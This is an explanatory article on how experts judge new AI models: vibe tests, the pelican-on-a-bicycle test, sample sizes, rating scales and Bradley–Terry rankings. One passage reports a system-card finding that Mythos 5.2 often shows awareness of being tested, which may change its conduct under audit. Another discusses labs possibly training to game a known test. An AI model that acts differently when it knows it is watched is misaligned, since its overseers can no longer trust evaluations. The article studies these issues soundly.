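# Do New AI Models Impress Experts? How Judgements of a Release Are Formed, Collected and Compared

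## What does it mean to say that a new model impresses experts?

An expert impression of an AI model is a knowledgeable person's overall judgement of it, formed by using the model or reading its work. These judgements tend to be about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time of their release. Most are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. New ones come out often. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released at least four between June and November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names. Claude Fable is open to all users and has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations can apply for access to Claude Mythos, which is the same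 underlying model with looser safeguards.

The other common evidence about a new model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they eventually become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. People then rely more on judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, came close to that point in March 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the model's 50 percent time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time) at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A range that wide gives little help in telling strong models apart. In June, METR (2026) tested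 the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Three more terms recur in accounts of a release. An early tester is someone outside the developer who receives a model before the public does. A system card is the document a developer publishes at release to report the model's tests and risks. A reference model is the earlier or rival model that someone judges the new one against.

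### Four claims in one word

"Impressive" can mean that a model is better than its predecessor, better than expected, better than a human expert, or more useful in the speaker's own work. Reviewers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, though each meaning needs different evidence.

A reviewer who calls a new model better has to name the model it is compared with, because two reviewers who choose different models can reach different verdicts and both be right. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reported that Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by more than 10% on most of the 14 benchmarks that Anthropic ran. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, compared it with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work. He judged Fable 5.2 not appreciably better for most purposes but clearly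 the one to use for difficult, complex or long tasks.

Whether a model is better than expected depends on a prior forecast, or at least on a trend line. METR's June evaluation of Mythos 5 keeps the two questions apart. The model generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR nevertheless called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, because earlier models had been improving at about that pace. Someone who had expected progress to stall would have looked at the same results and been astonished. (The pull of an earlier number or expectation on a later judgement has a name, anchoring.)

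A comparison with human experts needs to specify which humans. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, used Fable 5.2 before its launch and asked whether it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. His answer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) was "almost", but he used different standards for different tasks. He compared the model's short film with what a human expert could do "with code alone", which is not how experts usually make films. Its business plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it. According to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an account of the review on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, its research paper exceeded, on first reading, what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. Good students are a demanding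 standard for a machine, but a lower one than the "most human experts" in his definition.

A model's usefulness in an expert's own work can differ from all of this. Katie Parrott and Dan Shipper test models for Every, a media company whose staff use them heavily. In *Vibe Check* (2026), they recalled that the first Fable was the most powerful coding model they had ever tested, but also slow and hard to understand. Usefulness can also be measured. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. That figure compares two AI models on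 a single task and does not measure the gain over working without AI.

An invented case shows that one of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. A patent attorney works with model A, and its maker releases model B. On a benchmark of 200 patent questions, A answers 120 correctly and B answers 130, so B is better than its predecessor. Forecasters had predicted 150 by extrapolating from earlier models, so B is worse than expected. Experienced attorneys average 170, so B does not beat a human expert. B also takes twenty minutes to produce an answer, compared with two for A, and the attorney still has to check every line, so her working day gets longer. One reviewer could call B a clear advance and another could call it a disappointment, even if they agreed on all these facts.

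### Who the experts are and what they can see

Specialists can tell whether an answer in their field is correct, original or merely fluent, but they can judge little outside it. With some models, their questions may be answered by a different model from the one they mean to test. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, many biology and cybersecurity queries go automatically to less capable models. Stephen Turner, who blogs about the life sciences, used a single prompt to have Fable 5.2 build a web page that turns sentences into DNA and reassembles them, which took about 15 minutes. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) was impressed but added that real biology work would probably hit a guardrail, so his praise is good evidence about the model's web programming but weak evidence about its biology.

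Even with full access, a specialist cannot observe what would have happened without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which includes trials in which experts used the model on demanding scientific problems. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders thought that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants may well have been right about how much time the model saved them, even though the work they produced with it was mostly impractical.

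Heavy users, especially programmers, spend many hours doing real work with a model. They notice its speed, its cost, whether it explains its work, and what happens when it runs for days. But they see it only on their own tasks, with habits they built around earlier models, and they nearly always know which model they are using.

The developer's own staff see more of a model than anyone else. They use unreleased versions, know what went into the training, and can watch colleagues work with the model for months. They also have a stake in its success, and the company chooses what the public hears. Deutscher reported that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, and that the model ran 1,000 agents (copies of itself working in parallel), which finished in about eight days. The result is remarkable, but readers can infer little from one success about how often such projects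 fail, which staff are in a position to know.

Outside evaluators such as METR compare models more systematically than reviewers do because they reuse tasks they have already given to other models, but limited access is their weakness. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model through an API. Its assessment relied mainly on other material, including Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR (2026) said in its summary on Opus 5.5 that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR signed off on the final text.

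A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem for every kind of evaluator. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Because the audit looks for misconduct, the problem affects judgements of safety more than judgements of skill.

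Forecasters do not need to use the model. They work from release dates, published scores and earlier predictions, and are best placed to say whether a release is ahead of the trend. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a listing page, reports the kind of score they use. The model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranking first among 74 models on 10 November 2026. Such a score shows how a model compares with its rivals but not what it is like to work with, and it is less informative if the underlying tests are saturated.

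### One release as a sequence of judgements

People began forming opinions about Claude Fable 5.2 well before the public could use it. METR (2026) based its observations of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and dated them 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch. Anthropic's engineers were trying the model on their own projects, and Mollick had access as an early tester. At this stage the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to which version.

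In its 9 November announcement, Anthropic listed feats from prerelease testing, including solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. It also said that testers had found the new models clearer in their communication than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Such reports are common in release announcements. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June, it included a section of early feedback from customers who had run their own tests. The testers may be sincere, but the company chose whom to invite and which remarks to publish, so the published praise does not show how many testers were unimpressed.

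The system card, also written by the developer, is longer and less cheerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with the company's judgement that the model "advances the frontier" in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. The card for the 5.2 models included a more exact summary from METR, which believed Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results someone can check. METR relied mainly on a contest in training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic had told it. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

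Mollick's review appeared the same day and dealt largely with what METR's phrase leaves out. He had given the model vibe tests, informal trials in which a person picks the prompts and judges the answers by personal criteria. In one, the model had to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model noticed neither fault until he complained. Another fault took days to surface, so an afternoon's trial would have missed it. According to 凤凰网, Mollick had a team of agents building 3D worlds, and they produced 328 in two days. He then told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. Within days output had dropped to around ten new worlds a day, and he found that the agents had built a bureaucracy around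 the polishing, with a rulebook of 87,000 words.

From launch day, anyone with an account could try Fable 5.2 for $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $40 per million of output. At these prices, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, could afford only a few minutes at a time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) trusted Mollick to be honest and called his account a convincing demonstration. Turner adapted Mollick's prompt, and Mowshowitz cited Mollick's verdict. Within a week, several published opinions relied at least partly on Mollick's trials, so a reader who counted them as independent would have overestimated the evidence.

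After a week of public use, discussion had shifted to when the model was worth using. Mowshowitz kept using Opus 5.5 for most things, and he thought it was better for editing. Careful measurement takes even longer. METR published its pilot on Fable 5 on 30 November, almost six months after that model's launch, and by then Anthropic had replaced it twice.

Access to a model can also change after launch, and the developer does not fully control it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that government directives had forced the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) describes new guardrails, limited access and mixed reactions from developers when Fable 5 returned in July. Reviews from June and July therefore cover slightly different products under the same model name.

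### Why the verdict matters

Expert verdicts most obviously affect which models people adopt. Few people can run their own comparison every time a model appears, so they follow reviewers they trust. If a reviewer doesn't say which model the new one was compared with, readers may choose an expensive model for work that a less capable one does just as well.

Forecasts also depend on how a new model compares with the trend. Forecasters can keep extending the trend line as long as releases stay on it, but a release well above it brings forward estimates of when AI will do most AI research. This is why METR's 2026 evaluations focus on AI research and development, and on whether a model would dramatically accelerate the work of the company that made it.

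These judgements have their most serious consequences in safety. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged this class of model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards. Such decisions refer to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards or closer review. Somebody has to judge whether a model has reached one. In his review of the 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement, and he called such marginal assessments "a function of vibes". He thought most of those judgements were good and agreed with the one on biology, but he rejected the company's conclusion that Mythos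 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. He cited METR's estimate from just days earlier that AI was already speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

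## How do experts test a new model in its first days?

Most people who try a new model in its first days rely on informal vibe tests, the kind Mollick gave Fable 5.2. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *From Feelings to Metrics*, using a survey, a collection of public reviews and an experiment.

They surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through posts on X and Reddit. About half (47%) called themselves experts in AI or machine learning, nearly all the rest had some other technical background, and 92% used AI tools daily. Of all the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered a further question, 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. Still, half chose 5 or 6 when asked how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7.

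The most common method was to try tasks from one's own work (74%), followed by comparing different models' answers (65%). Fewer people gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handled them (45%) or reran the same prompt to see whether the answer was stable (39%). Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), ahead of clarity (59%) and fit with the person's own workflow (41%). About half improvised their prompts each time, and only 10% kept a consistent set. When people improvise new prompts for each model, part of any difference they notice may come from the prompts.

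The volunteers had responded to posts about a study of vibe testing, so the 82% probably overstates how common the habit is, even among experts. The collection of reviews can't show how common it is either, because Itzhak and colleagues picked the 40 public reports (20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles) for variety and left out any that discussed only benchmark scores. It is still a good guide to what vibe tests look like. The researchers extracted and labelled the individual tests with two language models, which they had chosen by vibe testing, as they note in a footnote. They then checked the results by hand.

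### Choosing the questions and the standard

Itzhak and colleagues define vibe testing as evaluating a model by interacting with it and adapting both the input and the criteria for judging the output, whereas a benchmark fixes both in advance for everyone.

They found seven input dimensions, or ways in which people vary what they test: the type of task, its complexity, how far it is set in a real situation, the role or audience the prompt specifies, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how tight its constraints are, and whether it comes with reference material such as a document or existing code. The output dimensions cover how people judge the answers. They include correctness, clarity, how tiring an answer is to read, its tone, whether the user can put it straight to work, whether the model resists instructions, how it handles ambiguity, how consistent it is, whether it behaves safely, and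 whether it seems human. They also include how a person sets up the comparison, for example side by side or over several runs.

In one review in the collection, a Tom's Guide reviewer asked two models to explain a concept to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking. The reviewer praised one answer as intuitive and the other as detailed and methodical. A second person could run the same prompt, agree with both descriptions, and prefer the other model because she likes methodical answers, without either of them being wrong.

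### An automated vibe test

To find out how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version and ran it on short Python exercises from two existing benchmarks. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a brief description of a user into a profile, which lists the kind of prompts the user would write and the qualities the user values in an answer.
2. A language model rewrites each exercise as that user might ask it, without changing the underlying task.
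3. Two competing models answer, and software tests check their code. If only one answer is correct, it wins. Otherwise language models act as judges and compare the answers on seven qualities from the user's point of view. The importance of each quality to that user, on a scale from 1 to 5, decides how much it counts towards the overall winner.

The judges see each pair twice, in opposite orders, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first.

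The researchers invented four users. One, a beginner student, cares most about clarity and a human feel, while another, an advanced developer, cares most about fit with the workflow. One exercise asks for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in a single binary digit. The student wants simple code in pieces that fit a notebook, with a short explanation before each piece and a few small experiments to try afterwards. The developer wants only the final code and a very brief note.

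The table gives the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company. A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which one model's output is judged better than the other's for the same task. Ties, at most 3% of these comparisons, do not count as wins.

| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
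| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The column for the original prompts shows the effect of criteria alone. On identical exercises, the judges nearly always chose the small model, GPT-OSS-20B, for the beginner and GPT-5.1 for the developer. Personalising the prompts as well reversed the judges' choice for both the beginner and the intermediate learner. After reading the answers, the researchers suggest this is because GPT-5.1 tends to be concise unless someone asks for more, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. A beginner who sends only the exercise gets a better lesson from GPT-OSS-20B, but one who asks for a lesson can get it from GPT-5.1.

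As a control, the neutral rewrites changed the wording without adding anything about the user. The results hardly changed, so rephrasing alone does not explain the reversal. A second control added only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the developer. With these additions, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 16% for the beginner and fell from 91% to 84% for the developer. Most of these prompts were shorter than the neutral rewrites, so extra length can't fully explain the reversal either.

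Other pairs of models gave mixed results. Personalisation raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o from 9% to 94% for the beginner, but it made little difference for most users between two Qwen models of different sizes. The models solved most of the exercises. When the researchers counted every exercise that both models got right as a tie, ties made up over 90% of the GPT and Qwen comparisons on the original prompts, so the judges were mostly choosing between two correct answers on style.

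All of these verdicts came from language models, and two of the three judges in the table were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves. Without their votes, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the beginner's personalised comparisons, but its share for the developer dropped from 58% to 40%. Itzhak and colleagues also asked six graduate students to judge 32 comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language models 89% of the time, although the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two machine judges agreed. On the eight personalised comparisons, the students agreed with one another only 40% of the time and with the language models 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. They found the work exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longer answers. The evidence that different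 criteria lead to different winners is decent, but only machine judges have so far shown the reversal under personalised prompts, and a larger human study could overturn it.

### Tasks that earlier models failed

Some experts keep private tests. Mollick recommends an "impossibility list" of things that AI cannot do today but almost can, and trying them again on every new model. When Willison (2024) quoted this advice in July, Mollick's example was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Such a list has a clear advantage over a general impression because it sets the point of comparison in advance. If the old model failed a task and the new one succeeds, the expert has a specific example to show others.

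Luck can still distort the result, because language models give different answers to the same prompt. If an expert added a task to the list after a single failure, the old model might have passed it on a second attempt. Unless she runs the old model again alongside the new one, she may credit the new model with progress that didn't happen.

Testers can also run out of tasks that models fail. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about nearly every major release, advises his readers to save such tasks. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) reported with some embarrassment that his own had "fallen one-by-one". He wanted developers to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and succeed on the new one, which would excite him more than a single-digit gain on a benchmark. Seven months later, he spent about five and a half hours with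 Fable 5 on its release day. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) called it "something of a beast" and said the hard part was finding tasks that it couldn't do.

Trick questions stop working for much the same reason. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke gives an example that used to fool models: if someone puts a ball in a box and the box in a pocket, where is the ball? Fooling today's models takes more devious questions, which Goedecke thinks give a weaker signal because plenty of strong models fail particular trick questions for no obvious reason.

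### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison's best-known test is the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a text model has to work out where each wheel, leg and feather goes. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* that he asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane, and that he has dozens of other tests. He thinks such drawings give a sense of how well a model understands the relations between things.

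Willison meant the pelican as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. To his surprise, the quality of the drawings roughly matched the usefulness of the models for a while. The drawings from October 2024 were junk, and later models drew better ones. He stopped seeing that connection on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic released new models on the same day. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running on his laptop, drew a good bicycle, while Claude Opus 4.7 got the frame wrong twice. In his post that day, Willison (2026) preferred Qwen's drawing but very much doubted that the small model was the more powerful or useful of the two. He then tried a test he had been keeping secret, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. Because he published the result, he can no longer use the flamingo as a secret test.

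A famous test also gives developers a reason to prepare for it. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) argues that they would get caught, because Willison would ask for other creatures on other vehicles and see worse drawings. It also quotes an OpenAI employee denying that the company tunes its models for SVG art. Three months later, Jeff Dean of Google posted an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. Willison concluded that the labs might have been paying attention after all. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) says that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

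Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out the check that Willison had proposed. He asked seven models to draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and had a language model score the 1,008 pictures. If a developer had trained specifically on the famous prompt, its model should have drawn pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings would suggest. But the combination ranked 42nd of 48 overall, and after Castillo adjusted for how hard each combination is to draw, no model had a statistically significant advantage on it. Willison (2026) praised the work and said his own checks had only been random spot checks. The experiment could still miss a boost smaller than about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It also could not detect whether a developer had trained on SVG drawing in general, since that would improve all of its pictures. Google is the only company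 whose staff Willison (2026) knows to have worked on SVG specifically.

The pelican test can lose its value without anyone cheating, because it measures a skill that developers can improve separately from the rest of the model. Most new models are now good at it. In November 2026 Willison drew pelicans with Meta's small Muse Ember and found them comparable to those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. He still runs the test at each release, but he has added harder requests. For example, he asked both Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, within a day or so, for an animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York.

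Good drawings are also hard to rank. Goedecke asks which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet correctly on the pedals and the other adds spokes to the wheels. Such comparisons weren't needed when most of the bicycles were unrecognisable.

### How far ten prompts can be trusted

Even with well-chosen prompts, a small test leaves a lot to chance. Suppose that an expert would prefer the new model's answer on 60% of all the prompts she might ever give it, and the old model's on the other 40%, with no ties. She tries ten prompts that have nothing to do with one another. The chance that the new model wins at least six of them is

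P(6 or more wins) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10, ≈ 0.63,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts it wins. There is a 20% chance of a five-all draw and a 17% chance that the old model wins the majority. If a thousand people with her tastes each ran such a test, about 170 of them would conclude that the old model was better. They could all post their results honestly, and readers would see what looked like a real disagreement.

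A convincing result takes many more prompts. A common standard is to ask for an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that two equally good models would produce a false alarm only one time in twenty. The usual approximation for the number of prompts is

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194,

so she needs about 190. The 0.1 at the bottom is the distance between 60% and an even split. Because the formula squares it, halving the distance roughly quadruples the work, and a model that wins 55% of prompts would take about 780. A model that wins 80% needs only about 20. That is within reach of one person in an afternoon, so a big leap can be obvious on the first day while a modest improvement stays hidden.

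These numbers assume independent prompts. Ten variations on one programming problem are closer to a single prompt, and running one prompt ten times mainly measures how much the model's answers vary. Reporting only the best result makes the test even less reliable. Willison ran his pelican prompt on Fable 5.2 at all five reasoning settings, which control how long the model reasons before answering. He put the best drawing in his post, linked to the rest, and mentioned that the highest setting had produced no picture. Readers would have had a different impression of the model if he had shared only the best drawing.

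### Real work takes months

Goedecke thinks that real work is the informative test. He often gives a coding model a task that he is also doing himself. If the model fails, he has lost little time, and if it succeeds, it may catch something he missed. But he has to do the work too, because otherwise he can't tell whether the model's solution is any good. Trying a new model therefore takes time and effort that may be wasted, and when he wrote his post he was still deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex were worth it. His main example is GPT-5, which got a poor reception at launch and which he rated very highly three months later. By then, however, he had come to prefer GPT-5-Codex, a version adapted for programming, so some of the change in his opinion may be due to the different model.

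He thinks quicker tests do not exercise the skills that matter at work. He is unsure whether people can sense a model's ability just from talking to it, and thinks it would be very easy to fool oneself. He admits that he would struggle to see a model with GPT-4o's chatty style as very smart, even though it could be.

Willison's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 supports him. Willison, who tests models constantly, had early access over a weekend in November 2025 and used the model for a large reorganisation of one of his own software projects. In two days it did most of the work on changes to 39 files. His access ran out on the Sunday evening with a few problems left to solve, so he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. He still thought the new model was excellent, but he could not say with confidence that his work had revealed any meaningful difference between the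 two. By the following May he was describing that November as the point when coding agents went from often working to mostly working, and he said this had taken a little while to become clear.

A longer trial may end after the model has been superseded. By Willison's count, the title of best model changed hands five times in November 2025. An engineer who gave an old and a new model the same substantial task every working day would need about nine months to collect 190 comparisons, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only five months after Fable 5.

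## How can the impressions of many experts be collected and compared?

A group of 190 engineers would need a day to make the 190 comparisons that would take one engineer months. But their answers are worth pooling only if they all judged the same thing in a way that makes their judgements comparable. Researchers can collect these judgements through ratings, rubric scores, interviews, repeated anonymous estimates, or choices between pairs.

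### What a 7 means

Experts can rate a model on a scale, for example from 1 to 10 for usefulness. Ratings are quick to collect and, unlike a choice between two models, can show that both are poor. But people use the numbers differently. One lawyer gives a 7 to any draft she can repair in ten minutes, while another gives the same draft a 5 because he keeps 7 for drafts he could send to a client. If both lawyers rate every model, this difference largely cancels out. If a different panel rates each release, a model can gain a point because its panel was generous. An expert may also become stricter as models improve, and give three successive models a 7 although each was clearly better than the last.

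Survey researchers had trouble comparing people's ratings long before AI. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that concerned them. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades. The respondents also rated several invented people from short descriptions (anchoring vignettes). Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below even that of the character who suffered in silence. When the researchers compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the characters, Mexico ranked above China.

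For AI models, the vignettes could be three fixed samples of work: one weak, one decent and one excellent. Suppose the generous lawyer rates these 4, 6 and 9 and gives the new model a 7, while the strict lawyer rates them 2, 4 and 8 and gives it a 5. Both place the model between the decent and excellent samples. Three vignettes create seven possible positions (below the lowest, level with it, between it and the middle one, and so on), and experts can compare positions even when their raw numbers differ. If they rate the same samples again at the next release, they can see whether their standards have risen.

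This only works if each expert applies the same standard to the samples as to the model, and if all the experts judge the samples alike. A litigator and a tax lawyer may disagree about which sample is the excellent one, and then they have no common scale. Seven positions are also rather coarse, since two strong models could easily both rank above the best sample.

### Rubrics, interviews and the Delphi method

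A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria, with points for each. It measures how far a piece of work meets requirements set in advance, and it shows where a model gained or lost points. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long office tasks, for example, the model beat its predecessor overall and in the quality of its analysis, but its presentation was worse. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical, which is a reason to score each quality separately. Doing so made language models noticeably better judges, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve the judgements of crowd workers.

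A rubric misses whatever its writer did not think of. The joyless first version of Mollick's Auden course would have done well on a rubric for accuracy. The total also depends on how the criteria are weighted, so two experts who give the same scores on every criterion can still disagree about the winner if one of them cares twice as much about layout.

In a structured interview, everybody gets the same questions in the same order, and the researchers sort the answers into categories. Interviews are good for learning why an expert prefers a model, or what she has stopped using it for. But they are slow and depend on memory, and people tend to give tidy reasons for choices they made by feel. Sorting the answers takes judgement, so it is safer to have two researchers do it independently.

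The Delphi method suits questions with a numerical answer, such as how many days a professional would have needed without the model. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method in the early 1950s. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five rounds.

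Anonymity stops the most senior person from deciding the group's answer, but convergence alone is weak evidence that the answer is right. People may move towards the middle just because it is the middle, and members who have all read the same launch-day reviews can converge on the same mistake. Dalkey later tested the method on students, using questions with known answers, and found that anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not. Several rounds can take weeks, which is slow when developers release new models every month or two.

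### From votes to a ranking

Most large collections of opinion about AI models use pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. This avoids the problem of the rating scale, but a single vote does not show how big the difference was, or whether either answer was any good. Win rates are also hard to compare, because a model that has faced weak opponents will win more often. The usual remedy is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

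The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 2 (60% of the time), and B beats C with the same odds, then A should beat C with odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. This always works out if each model i has a positive strength s_i and the odds that i beats j are s_i/s_j, because (s_A/s_B) × (s_B/s_C) = s_A/s_C. Turning the odds into a probability gives

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

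Scores that add are easier to read than strengths that multiply, so the next step is to write s_i = e^(θ_i), where θ_i is the model's score. Then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))),

and only the difference between the two scores matters.

To find the scores, a computer searches for the values that would have made the actual votes most probable. If i and j met n_ij times, and i won W_i comparisons in total, the best values satisfy

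W_i = Σ n_ij × P(i beats j), summed over all opponents j,

for every model i. In other words, each model's wins must equal the number that the formula predicts against the opponents it actually faced. A model that has faced strong opponents therefore needs fewer wins to earn the same score.

Leaderboards usually show these scores on the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant gives a rating R, and the formula becomes

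P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)).

For a model with a 50-point lead, the probability of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)) ≈ 0.57. With a 100-point lead it is about 0.64, so the better model still loses more than a third of the time. An expert who prefers a new model on 60% of her prompts is in effect rating it about 70 points ahead.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), the best-known voting site for AI models, at first updated its ratings after every vote, as chess ratings are updated after every game. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley–Terry, which fits scores to all the votes together. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that this method converges on the true scores, if such scores exist, while ratings that change vote by vote do not. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards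 can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of ranking systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had equal numbers of comparisons. Otherwise it could make a newcomer look too strong, and Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results. Arena has since added a reweighting step to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

The formula also places every model on a single scale, which people's preferences may not fit. Suppose a third of the experts rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of the experts prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each model wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score, even though no expert thinks they are equally good.

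Even when it is reasonable to rank models on a single scale, there may be too few votes to distinguish models with similar scores. Arena therefore lists a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Models with overlapping ranges count as tied, so a new model in first place may be statistically tied with several others.

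### Ties, length and formatting

The simplest way to handle a tied vote is to give each side half a win. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson proposed adding ties to the formula as a third outcome, which becomes more likely the closer the two sides are in strength. The way ties are counted can change the result substantially. A model with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 40% if ties count as losses, 60% if they count as half a win, and 67% if they are dropped. A developer who adds wins and ties together can report 80%.

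Voters may also reward answers for looking thorough. To correct for this, Arena adds style to the formula:

log-odds that i beats j = θ_i − θ_j + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in headings) + …

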